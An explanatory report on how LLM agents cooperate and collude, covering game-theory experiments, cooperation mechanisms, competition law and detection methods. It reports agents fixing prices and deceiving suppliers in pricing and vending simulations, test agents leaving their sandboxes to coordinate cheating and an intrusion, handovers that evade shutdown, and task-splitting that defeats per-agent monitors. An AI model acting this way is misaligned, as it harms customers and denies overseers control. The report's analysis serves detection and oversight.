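*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in repeated games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its reasoning ability was. Turning on reasoning changed the rate by half a percentage point for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by two points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newest models played only scripted opponents, with one trial per condition, so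 their exact ranking is uncertain.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences between models. Over 20 rounds with scripted partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time. The partner's behaviour mattered far more than the model. Cooperation averaged 91% when the partner followed a generous strategy and 18% when it followed an exploitative one.

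Recent models can therefore cooperate readily when a partner can respond to their actions, even though they defect when it can't. An upgrade can change how readily they cooperate. Affonso's figures for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while those for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A platform that relies on its users' agents being naturally cooperative would have to check again with every new version.

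### Repetition

Repetition means the same two agents meet again and remember what happened. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let *δ* be the chance that another round follows the current one, or more generally the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to this one.

An agent that always cooperates earns 3 now, 3*δ* from the next round, 3*δ*² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). An agent that defects earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good when

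3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, or *δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting. The denominator is the defector's first payoff minus its payoff once punishment begins. With an 80% chance of another round, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9. With a 30% chance, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection 5.4.

A known final round undermines this logic, because nobody can punish a defection in it. Selfish agents defect in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Models follow this reasoning to different degrees. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, when partners were generous, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round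 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A platform can reduce the problem by not fixing an end date, or by holding back a payment until after the last exchange.

Permanent punishment also lets a single mistake end cooperation for good. If each of two agents has a 1% chance per round of defecting by accident, the chance that cooperation survives 50 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, is milder because it forgives an agent that returns to cooperation. Some models behave almost as if they punished permanently. After a partner defected, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in the next round only 0.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even so, language models are generally competent at repeated play. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) entered them in a tournament against 240 established strategies,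 and they matched or beat the best.

### Reputation

On a large platform, two agents may never meet again. A reputation system lets new partners read a record of an agent's past behavior instead of relying on their own memory, as when buyers consult a seller's ratings. If every later partner reads the record and refuses to cooperate with a past defector, an agent has to weigh the gain from defecting now against the loss of later cooperation, just as it would if it dealt with the same partner repeatedly.

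In practice, some partners will not check the record. Suppose a share *q* do and the rest cooperate with anyone. A known defector then earns an average of *q* + 5(1 − *q*) per round, or 5 − 4*q*, and cooperating earns at least as much as defecting only if *q* × *δ* is at least 0.5. If *δ*, the chance of another round, is 80%, at least 62.5% of partners have to check.

Records can also mislead. An agent that punishes a defector has to defect itself, and a record that lists only its own moves makes it look like a cheat. One solution is a rule called standing, under which an agent loses its good reputation only by defecting against a partner whose reputation is good. Applying the rule requires knowing who the agent's partner was and what that partner had done before. The platform also has to stop agents from escaping a bad record by returning under a new name.

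### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that can act for the agents under a plan published in advance. In the data-service example, the plan could be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows what A earns.

| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates alone | B defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate alone** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
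| **Defect alone** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than either alternative, and it is better if B delegates too. The same holds for B, so both can delegate without trusting each other, though they do have to trust the mediator to follow its plan.

### Contracts

A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose a defector has to pay the other side an amount *t*. If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 − *t* by defecting, so cooperation is better when *t* is more than 2. If B defects, A earns *t* by cooperating. By defecting it earns 1, because the two agents' payments cancel out. Cooperation is then better when *t* is more than 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. With a payment of 3, the game becomes:

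| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The two selfish agents now cooperate, and neither pays the other. Both have a reason to sign, since without the contract they would defect and earn 1 each. If one does defect, the payment compensates the other, whereas the punishments in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game only destroyed tokens.

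### What the four rules can achieve in theory

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, as each player here prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under any of the four rules, selfish players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own strategy at any point, even after someone has broken the agreement, so the players would carry out their threats.

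The theorem applies to repetition and reputation only when the chance of another round is high enough. For reputation, the proof also requires complete records that include the histories of a partner's past partners. If agents see only their partner's own record, the proof establishes only a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats nobody would carry out.

Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that cooperation is possible. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the others to defect and reject every contract gains nothing by behaving differently. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models reach the cooperative equilibrium.

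### How models did under each rule

*CoopEval* compares the rules using the same models and games. The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They made more than 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas, playing every combination of models three times. In the repeated versions, there was an 80% chance of another round, and agents saw the last three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, repetition can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%, again the same threshold, and 80% is well above that.

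Under mediation and contracting, every agent proposed a mediator or contract, and a vote selected one. Contracts took effect only if every agent signed. The scores below run from 0 (what agents earn if all defect) to 1 (what they earn if all cooperate). The last two columns show the published payoffs for two of the games, converted to this scale.

| Rule | All four dilemmas | Prisoner's dilemma | Three-player public goods game |
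|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Repetition, mediation and contracting did almost equally well in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Most of contracting's overall lead came from the public goods game, in which three agents decide whether to contribute to a common pool. An agent that punishes a free-rider by withholding its own contribution also hurts the third agent, while a contract charges only the free-rider. This difference matters to platform designers because most shared resources have more than two users.

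In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. But agents did not always use the winning proposal well. GPT-4o often failed to delegate even when delegating was its best choice, and it scored only 0.24 under mediation.

Contracts also shifted points between agents in ways that mutual cooperation would not have. In the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points under contracting, more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1.04 it earned with no rule, although its result varied widely between repetitions. The average score across agents can therefore be high even when one of them would have been better off without the contract.

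### What happens when owners switch to better agents

The averages above assume all six models are equally common. On a real platform, owners would copy agents that earn more and abandon those that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology. At each of 1,000 steps, they multiplied each model's share of the population by *e* raised to the power of 0.1 times its average payoff, then rescaled the shares to add up to 100%.

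Suppose half the agents sharing the data service always cooperate and half always defect. Cooperators earn 3 from half their partners and 0 from the rest, for an average of 1.5. Defectors average 3. After one step the defectors' share rises to about 54%, and it keeps rising until hardly any cooperators are left and almost everyone earns 1. With a contract payment of 3, cooperators earn 3 from every partner and defectors average 1.5. The cooperators' share then rises to about 54% after one step, and they eventually take over.

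The simulations with real models followed the same pattern. Without a rule, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, disappeared from the population. The score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracting. Some models did well only while there were others to exploit. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest as the population changed.

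Competition among agents can thus support cooperation when the rules reward it. But the simulation is narrower than a real market. It selects among six models with fixed behaviour, so no owner can build a new agent designed to exploit the rule. It also leaves out price and speed, which real owners consider. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the simulation for reputation, because an agent's payoff under reputation depends on a series of changing partners.

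### Why reputation did badly

Agents often did not treat a good record as a reason to cooperate. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. Several models also defected in the first round of the harder games, before there was any record, so bad records spread quickly. The agents' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions or strategies in 58% of cases, more often than under any other rule.

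Adding the records of earlier partners lowered the score from 0.321 to 0.227, even though the theorem's proof relies on those records. In the prisoner's dilemma, the version with these records scored 0.54 when agents saw two past rounds, 0.36 with three and 0.41 with four. *The Memory Curse* (2026) also finds that long histories can reduce cooperation, though only for some models. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80, while Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated, regardless of the history's length.

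Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that the rules differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a rule changes and act on it. A contract states the new payoffs directly. With a reputation record, each agent has to work out what the history predicts and how to respond, and the agents in *CoopEval* had no way to agree on how to interpret it. People, too, often judge reputations by simple rules instead of tracing who did what to whom.

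A simple label may work better than a detailed record. De Melo and colleagues told models that a questionnaire had identified their partner as cooperative or competitive. Averaged over generous and exploitative partners, the newer models cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners labeled cooperative and 41.5% with those labeled competitive. A platform could apply the standing rule itself and show agents only the result, such as "in good standing". This mechanism remains untested, because the partners in the study followed a script and could not lose their label by defecting.

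### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

Agents running on the same model may have another reason to cooperate, because each can expect the other to reason as it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this by telling nine models how similar they were to their partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% when the reported similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero.

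Kundu and colleagues describe this behaviour with a new kind of equilibrium. Suppose both agents plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. It assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise stick to the plan. With *CoopEval*'s payoffs, defecting earns *b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b* on average and cooperating earns 2, so cooperating is at least as good when *b* is 0.5 or more. If the agent instead expects a dissimilar partner to do the opposite of what it does, cooperating is at least as good only when similarity is 75% or more. At *b* = 0, the new equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

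This reasoning depends on the score predicting how the partner will act. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised it as noise. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%. Models also tended to overestimate their similarity to others when they judged it from written explanations. A dishonest party could exploit both weaknesses by inventing a high score.

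In tests with measured scores, those based on moral dilemmas or personality questions recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, but those based on a very hard academic exam recovered less than 2% because the models' answers differed too much. The 72% result comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone, where similarity ranks below both mediation (0.83) and repetition (0.77). Kundu and colleagues rank the 72% result just above mediation, but they compare it with mediation's average over four games. Similarity also worked poorly with more than two players.

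### What the experiments leave out

In *CoopEval*, the software has a complete record of what each agent did and collects every payment. A real platform can count requests to a data service but may be unable to verify that an agent shared everything it promised. The games are also short and have fixed payoffs, and the prisoner's dilemma is so widely discussed that the models' training data probably includes many analyses of it. Tewolde cautions that the scores cover only one or two versions of each rule. A reputation system with a shared norm, or a contract system without a vote, might rank quite differently.

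A more basic limitation is that the scores count only the players' payoffs. Two petrol stations that agree to compensate each other for any price cut have also solved their prisoner's dilemma, but at their customers' expense. The theorem applies equally to this collusion and to an agreement to protect a shared server, and selection would favour the colluding agents. Similarity signals carry the same risk, since agents that recognise copies of themselves could side with each other against their users.

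### How a platform designer would choose

The choice depends mainly on what the platform can observe and enforce.

| Rule | What it requires | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same agents meet often, with no known last round | Long-term supply between two firms | Weak in larger groups; mistakes can end cooperation |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and records that agents can interpret | Markets where strangers trade | Did worst in tests |
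| Mediation | A trusted third party that can act for the agents | Scheduling, routing and access to shared resources | Weaker models may not delegate |
| Contracting | Verifiable actions and enforceable payments | Measurable duties, such as request limits or delivery times | Can shift money unfairly or support collusion |

Where the platform can verify actions and collect payments, a contract is the best starting point, especially for more than two agents. The payment must be larger when detection is imperfect. If the platform catches a defector with probability *d* and wrongly charges a cooperator with probability *f*, the condition in the data-service example becomes (*d* − *f*) × *t* > 2. A platform that catches half of all defections needs a payment above 4 if it never charges cooperators, and above 5 if it wrongly charges them 10% of the time. Collecting deposits in advance keeps agents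 from leaving without paying.

If payments are impractical but the platform controls access to the resource, the platform can act as the mediator. For the data service, the mediator could be a scheduler that spreads out requests from all the agents that delegate to it. Repeated interaction needs no central authority once agents can recognise each other, so it suits pairs of firms that deal with each other regularly. Reputation is the obvious option when strangers meet briefly and nobody can enforce a contract, but so far a short label has worked better than a long history.

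The rules can also support one another. A marketplace could use contracts for what it can measure, such as late delivery, and reputation for what it can't, such as the quality of advice. It could write the standard contracts itself to protect weaker agents from bad terms. It could also restrict what contracts cover, allowing agents to pay each other for exceeding a request limit but not for lowering a price.

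Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each rule, modelled on the documents that AI companies release with new models. The card would list what the rule requires, what it guarantees in theory, which version the designers tested, and what failures they saw. For the data service, the card should also list who pays if the request meter is wrong, since a faulty meter would charge agents that kept to the limit.

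## Detecting collusion and unauthorised coordination

The rules that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. An outside observer has to distinguish the two, often with only prices or message logs. Collusion among sellers is the best-studied case, because economists have long known the conditions under which rivals can keep a price high.

### When rival sellers can keep a price high

Suppose three sellers buy the same product for $10 each and set a new price every day. All 120 customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split them equally. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If everyone charges $15, each seller has 40 customers and earns $200. If one seller cuts its price to $14.99, it gets all 120 customers and earns $598.80. The others then have a reason to go lower, and the cuts stop only when the price is close to $10 and nobody earns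 much. In a single round, charging about $10 is the Nash equilibrium.

Repetition changes the calculation, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each seller expects that any price cut will bring the price down to $10 for good. Let *n* be the number of sellers, *Π* their total profit per round at the high price, and *δ*, as before, the weight on the next round. A seller that keeps the price high earns *Π*/*n* in every round, which adds up to *Π*/[*n*(1 − *δ*)]. A seller that undercuts earns about *Π* once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is at least as good when

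1/[*n*(1 − *δ*)] ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. It rises with the number of sellers because each has a smaller share of the profit to protect, while a seller who undercuts the others still captures nearly all of it. The total profit *Π* cancels out, so the threshold is the same whether the markup is 50 cents or $5.

These thresholds are easy to meet when sellers can change prices often. If a seller values money a year from now at 90% of money today, the weight on tomorrow is 0.9997. Even if sellers take a month to discover a price cut, making each round effectively a month long, *δ* is still 0.99. Impatience alone would therefore rarely break up a cartel. The bigger obstacles are that sellers may disagree about the price or be unable to tell who is giving secret discounts, and that high profits may attract a newcomer who charges less.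 AI agents can check every public listing around the clock, which makes cheating easier to spot but doesn't keep newcomers out.

Economists observed silent collusion in simpler software before anyone tested language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. They answered a price cut with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to the high price. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which would be impractical for most real firms. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that agents running on GPT-4 soon reached high prices without this practice, and that harmless-looking changes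 to their instructions affected how high the prices went.

### Anthropic's pricing experiment

Anthropic ran the Bertrand game with groups of three to eight agents, each with the same wholesale price and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. Dividing a market this way is also collusion, since sellers with separate customers have no reason to compete on price. By round 3, the agents had agreed on explicit price floors.

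The agents still colluded when Anthropic removed every direct channel between them. They could see one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny.

Equal prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because fierce competition also produces them. If the wholesale price is $10, three sellers charging $10.01 are competing as hard as they can, while three charging $15 are not. Anthropic does not report how far above cost the matched prices were, so it is hard to judge how much the silent price matching would have hurt customers. The evidence for the agreed price floors is stronger, because the agents put them in writing.

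A real company might give its agents the same goal Anthropic did without much thought. An agent told only to maximise profit has no reason to avoid a cartel unless its training gives it one. A useful follow-up would test whether the price floors disappear when the agents are also told to obey competition law.

### Cartels in a simulated vending business

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, is closer to running a real business. Each agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating with them by email and setting its own prices. The machines are at the same location, customers almost always choose the cheapest option, and the agents can email one another. An agent's score is the money it has at the end.

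Claude models repeatedly formed cartels there. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed one, and its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved similarly. Anthropic attributed part of the problem to training. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, so Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8.

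The change removed only some of the misconduct. Anderson writes that the lying, cartels and threats disappeared with the training, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. The deception and the attempts to gain power over competitors did disappear. In one run, an Opus 4.8 agent noted that it could be reported for unfair behaviour, reasoned that the rules did not forbid price coordination, accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When the model turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so more to avoid a penalty than for ethical reasons, so such a model might collude wherever it expects no penalty.

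Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high. In the single-player version, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at the highest reasoning setting, and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. The gap was smaller at the next setting down, where Opus 4.7 finished with $7,971 and Opus 4.8 with $5,787. Andon Labs suspects that very long reasoning filled Opus 4.8's working memory and made it forget things, so the missing training probably explains only part of the loss. But training an agent to withstand cheats may also teach it to cheat. Anthropic says it is looking for training that improves business skills without this side effect.

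Later models did not show a steady improvement.

| Model | Results from 2026 | Collusion in Vending-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Proposed every cartel in five arena games |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part |

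Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this wide would occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But the share of its emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

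Whether a model colludes also depends on its rivals. In the five arena games, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations from Fable 5, while GPT-5.5 never did. A test of Opus 4.8 against GPT-5.5 alone might have found no collusion.

Cartels can also collapse. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of the July round, in which every agent paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If customers all went to the cheapest of three machines, this one-cent cut would raise Sol's profit on every 300 bottles sold at the location from $65 to $192. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that the agents emailed one another under pseudonyms. Undercutting protects customers while it lasts, but operators shouldn't rely on it because the agents may agree again after a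 price war.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three new models. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so an agent can do well in this market without a cartel. All three models still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. A model that does not collude may therefore be dishonest in other ways. Andon Labs does not explain why Opus 5.5 differed from Opus 5.

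### What competition law covers

Competition law mainly looks at how sellers arrived at a price. It treats an explicit agreement, shared pricing software and silent price matching quite differently, even if customers pay the same price.

Explicit agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal under the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They are illegal even when software carries them out. In 2015, an online poster seller agreed to plead guilty in the United States after he and his competitors used pricing algorithms to maintain prices they had fixed together. The price floors in Anthropic's experiment would have been this kind of agreement if human managers had set them.

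It is less clear how courts would treat a deal between two agents whose owners knew nothing about it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the firm's direction, and hold the firm liable for what the algorithm does. In the United States, prosecutors or plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and an owner might argue that it never made one. That argument would be risky for a company that finds a price-fixing email in its agent's outbox, particularly if it then keeps charging the agreed price.

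Competitors can coordinate prices through shared software without contacting each other directly. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, for using private data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the company from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and would let it train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old. But in August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade simply by licensing the same hotel pricing software, which did not share one hotel's confidential data with another.

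Since January 2026, California's AB 325 has banned using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. The definition covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. It could arguably apply to two shops whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's listings, but the shops would break the law only if there were also an agreement or coercion.

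Silent price matching is usually legal. A petrol station may copy the price of the station across the road, and both may realise that a price war would hurt them. American courts call this conscious parallelism and require further evidence of an agreement. European law also bans "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, but it lets companies adapt independently to what their competitors do. If the agents in Anthropic's second condition had worked for rival shops, the shops' customers might have paid the cartel price with no clear legal remedy. This gap existed before AI, but it matters more if agents can reliably keep prices high without exchanging messages.

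### An unplanned organisation of test agents

Agents can coordinate without authorisation even when there is no market and they aren't supposed to know about one another. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test, and each was meant to work alone. This was an evaluation, not a commercial deployment. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the company Hugging Face. The safeguards meant to keep the agents separate and contained had failed.

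The group developed a structure that OpenAI had not given it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its work to a successor with more. The successor assigned jobs to the others, and the group developed its own management rules. Some agents near the end of their runs took on experiments that could ruin their own chance of success. When one agent proposed contacting a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed.

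Most of the test agents never joined the board. If OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% were on it. But about 58% of the agents on the board joined the intrusion. Only a few considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

These findings come from a total of six days' work at OpenAI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and Axios reports that the agents sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong. The broad outline is therefore more certain than the details of who led whom.

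Anderson cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Claude Mythos 5 in separate evaluation runs used public code repositories to coordinate. This case seems less serious than that of OpenAI's agents, but it suggests that unauthorised coordination isn't limited to one developer.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Researchers have proposed three explanations for agents that coordinate or collude without permission. All three may contribute, and each suggests a different remedy.

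The first is training models to work as subagents, which OpenAI believes played an important role in making its agents defer to one another. This fits how the group behaved, since an agent that has learned to follow another agent's instructions may also follow instructions from agents with no authority over it. For example, one agent obeyed a stranger's veto.

No published experiment has compared otherwise identical models with and without subagent training in such a situation. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, and notes that confirming this would help show how easily the behaviour arises. He would find subagent training a less worrying cause than the main alternative, which is that agents trained on difficult tasks learn that recruiting others is generally useful. A developer could correct the first problem by teaching agents to check who is giving the orders, but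 the second would be harder to fix because recruiting others works.

Competitive training is the suspected cause of the misconduct in Vending-Bench, and the evidence there is better because Anthropic removed that training. But Opus 4.8 probably differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and it still joined cartels. Part of the explanation may be that collusion is profitable. An agent scored on its bank balance has a reason to fix prices however it was trained, and the agents in Anthropic's pricing game had the same reason.

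The third explanation is that agents imitate their peers. The OpenAI agent that cited its peers as a reason to continue the attack also recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task. But the agents on the message board were probably inclined to cheat before they found it, and they may have adopted the methods posted there because the methods worked rather than because other agents used them. Researchers could separate these effects by giving identical agents the same methods with and without evidence that other agents were using them.

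Anderson also expects problems from training that rewards each agent according to its apparent contribution to a group's result. Such training could encourage agents to exaggerate their work, or to hide it so that others can't claim it. A developer who thinks only about collusion could therefore end up with agents that cooperate too little.

Developers could have another model watch the training and penalise collusion. Anderson argues that this will not solve the problem while collusion still earns a high reward, because training will also favour agents that collude more subtly. A more reliable approach would be to change the task so that collusion no longer earns a high reward. In a pricing simulation, for instance, the developer could subtract from an agent's score whatever customers lose through agreed prices. The developer can calculate this loss in a simulation with known costs, but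 rarely in a real market.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Testing each agent carefully before it interacts with others may not prevent these problems, because a group can behave in ways that none of its members does alone.

Rules that are harmless individually can do harm in combination, so an inspector who examines each agent separately may find nothing wrong. Suppose each of the three sellers in the earlier example has an agent with the rule "match any lower price immediately". The rule sounds competitive, and customers would welcome it from any one seller, but if all three use it, a price cut wins no new customers. A seller who lowers the price from $15 to $14 still has 40 customers and now earns $160 a day instead of $200. No seller has a reason to cut, so the price stays at $15.

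Splitting a task among agents can hide its purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage by dividing the work into harmless-looking parts and giving them to separate subagents, each of which saw only its own part. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring one agent at a time fails against this tactic. An operator has to look at the combined work to recognise the tactic.

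A group can also outlast its members. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown from the people in charge. Anderson reports that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group. The handover on the message board suggests how this might happen. An agent can pass its plans to another and then stop when its run ends, as it should, so shutting down agents one by one never stops the project.

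The number of agents and their similarity also affect whether collusion succeeds. In the pricing model, one seller that refuses to join can ruin a cartel by charging less. Suppose eight agents are each 90% likely to be willing to collude. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight are willing is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90%. A marketplace whose sellers use different models is therefore more likely to include one that refuses, although different models can also collude, as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did.

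Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Combining agents can also make them safer, as when one agent catches another's mistake. There may be exceptions to the finding, since the effect probably depends on how the organisation divides authority and information, but a company can't assume in advance that a particular group will be one.

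### Signs of collusion and what they miss

How much anyone can detect depends on their position. A company that runs all the agents can read every message and repeat a run under different conditions. A marketplace operator can see listings and the messages sent through its system. A regulator usually starts from public prices and needs legal powers to get anything more. A seller with one agent may see only its own side of a conversation.

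| Sign | What it misses | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that propose price floors or divide customers | Silent matching and messages sent elsewhere | Legitimate talks between a supplier and a reseller |
| Equal prices well above cost | Cartels that divide customers or vary their prices | Shared costs that the observer can't see |
| Prices that stay high when costs fall | Cartels that pass on part of the saving | Old stock or slow price updates |
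| A brief price war, then a joint return to high prices | Stable cartels in which nobody cheats | A temporary surplus of stock |
| Separate agents using the same files or methods | Agents that share plans but act differently | Copies of one model making the same choice |
| Agents taking orders from an agent with no authority | Groups without a leader | Ordinary requests for help |
| Reports from other agents | Groups in which nobody reports | Mistaken or malicious accusations |

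Messages between agents are the clearest evidence of collusion when they exist, but a search for words such as "cartel" will miss many of them. In one run, Fable 5 first called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement with a competitor that could pass as "market stabilization". Reviewers should therefore look at what a message would accomplish, such as committing a competitor to a minimum price. An agent's written reasoning can also help, as it did here, but agents don't always record their reasons.

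Prices are more informative when an observer also knows the sellers' costs. Suppose the wholesale price in the earlier example falls from $10 to $8. Competing sellers should soon be charging little more than $8. If all three still charge $15 several weeks later, and none is selling old stock, the regulator has good reason to ask for their records. The evidence shows that customers are paying too much, but the sellers may have arrived at the price legally, without communicating.

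Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of contact among AI agents than among people. If most employees in separate offices gave a project the same unusual name, their manager would assume that they had talked. Copies of one model can choose the same name without communicating, as the duplicate branch names in Anthropic's game-building experiment showed. An operator can check for this by running the same agents in complete isolation. If their choices match as often as before, the similarity is not evidence of contact. Much stronger evidence would be an agent having information it could not have got independently, such as a random code given to only one of the others.

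**Sampling records** can uncover a large group of colluding agents but will probably miss a small one. Suppose 1,200 of 24,000 test agents (5%) are secretly working together. A reviewer who reads 50 records at random has a 92% chance of picking at least one of theirs. If only three agents collude, the chance is 0.6%. Even then, the reviewer may miss the collusion if the record shows only a harmless part of a larger plan. Reviewers can use connections between agents, such as files that several of them open without needing to, to find records worth reading together.

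An operator who controls the whole group can learn more by changing the conditions. It could hide rivals' prices from the agents, close their message channel, or replace one seller with a simple program that undercuts the rest for a while. When the undercutting ends, competing agents should keep their prices close to cost, whereas colluding agents may raise theirs together. Closing the channel is the weakest of these tests. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents without a channel still matched prices, so an operator who checked only whether the agreements had stopped would have wrongly concluded that the collusion had stopped.

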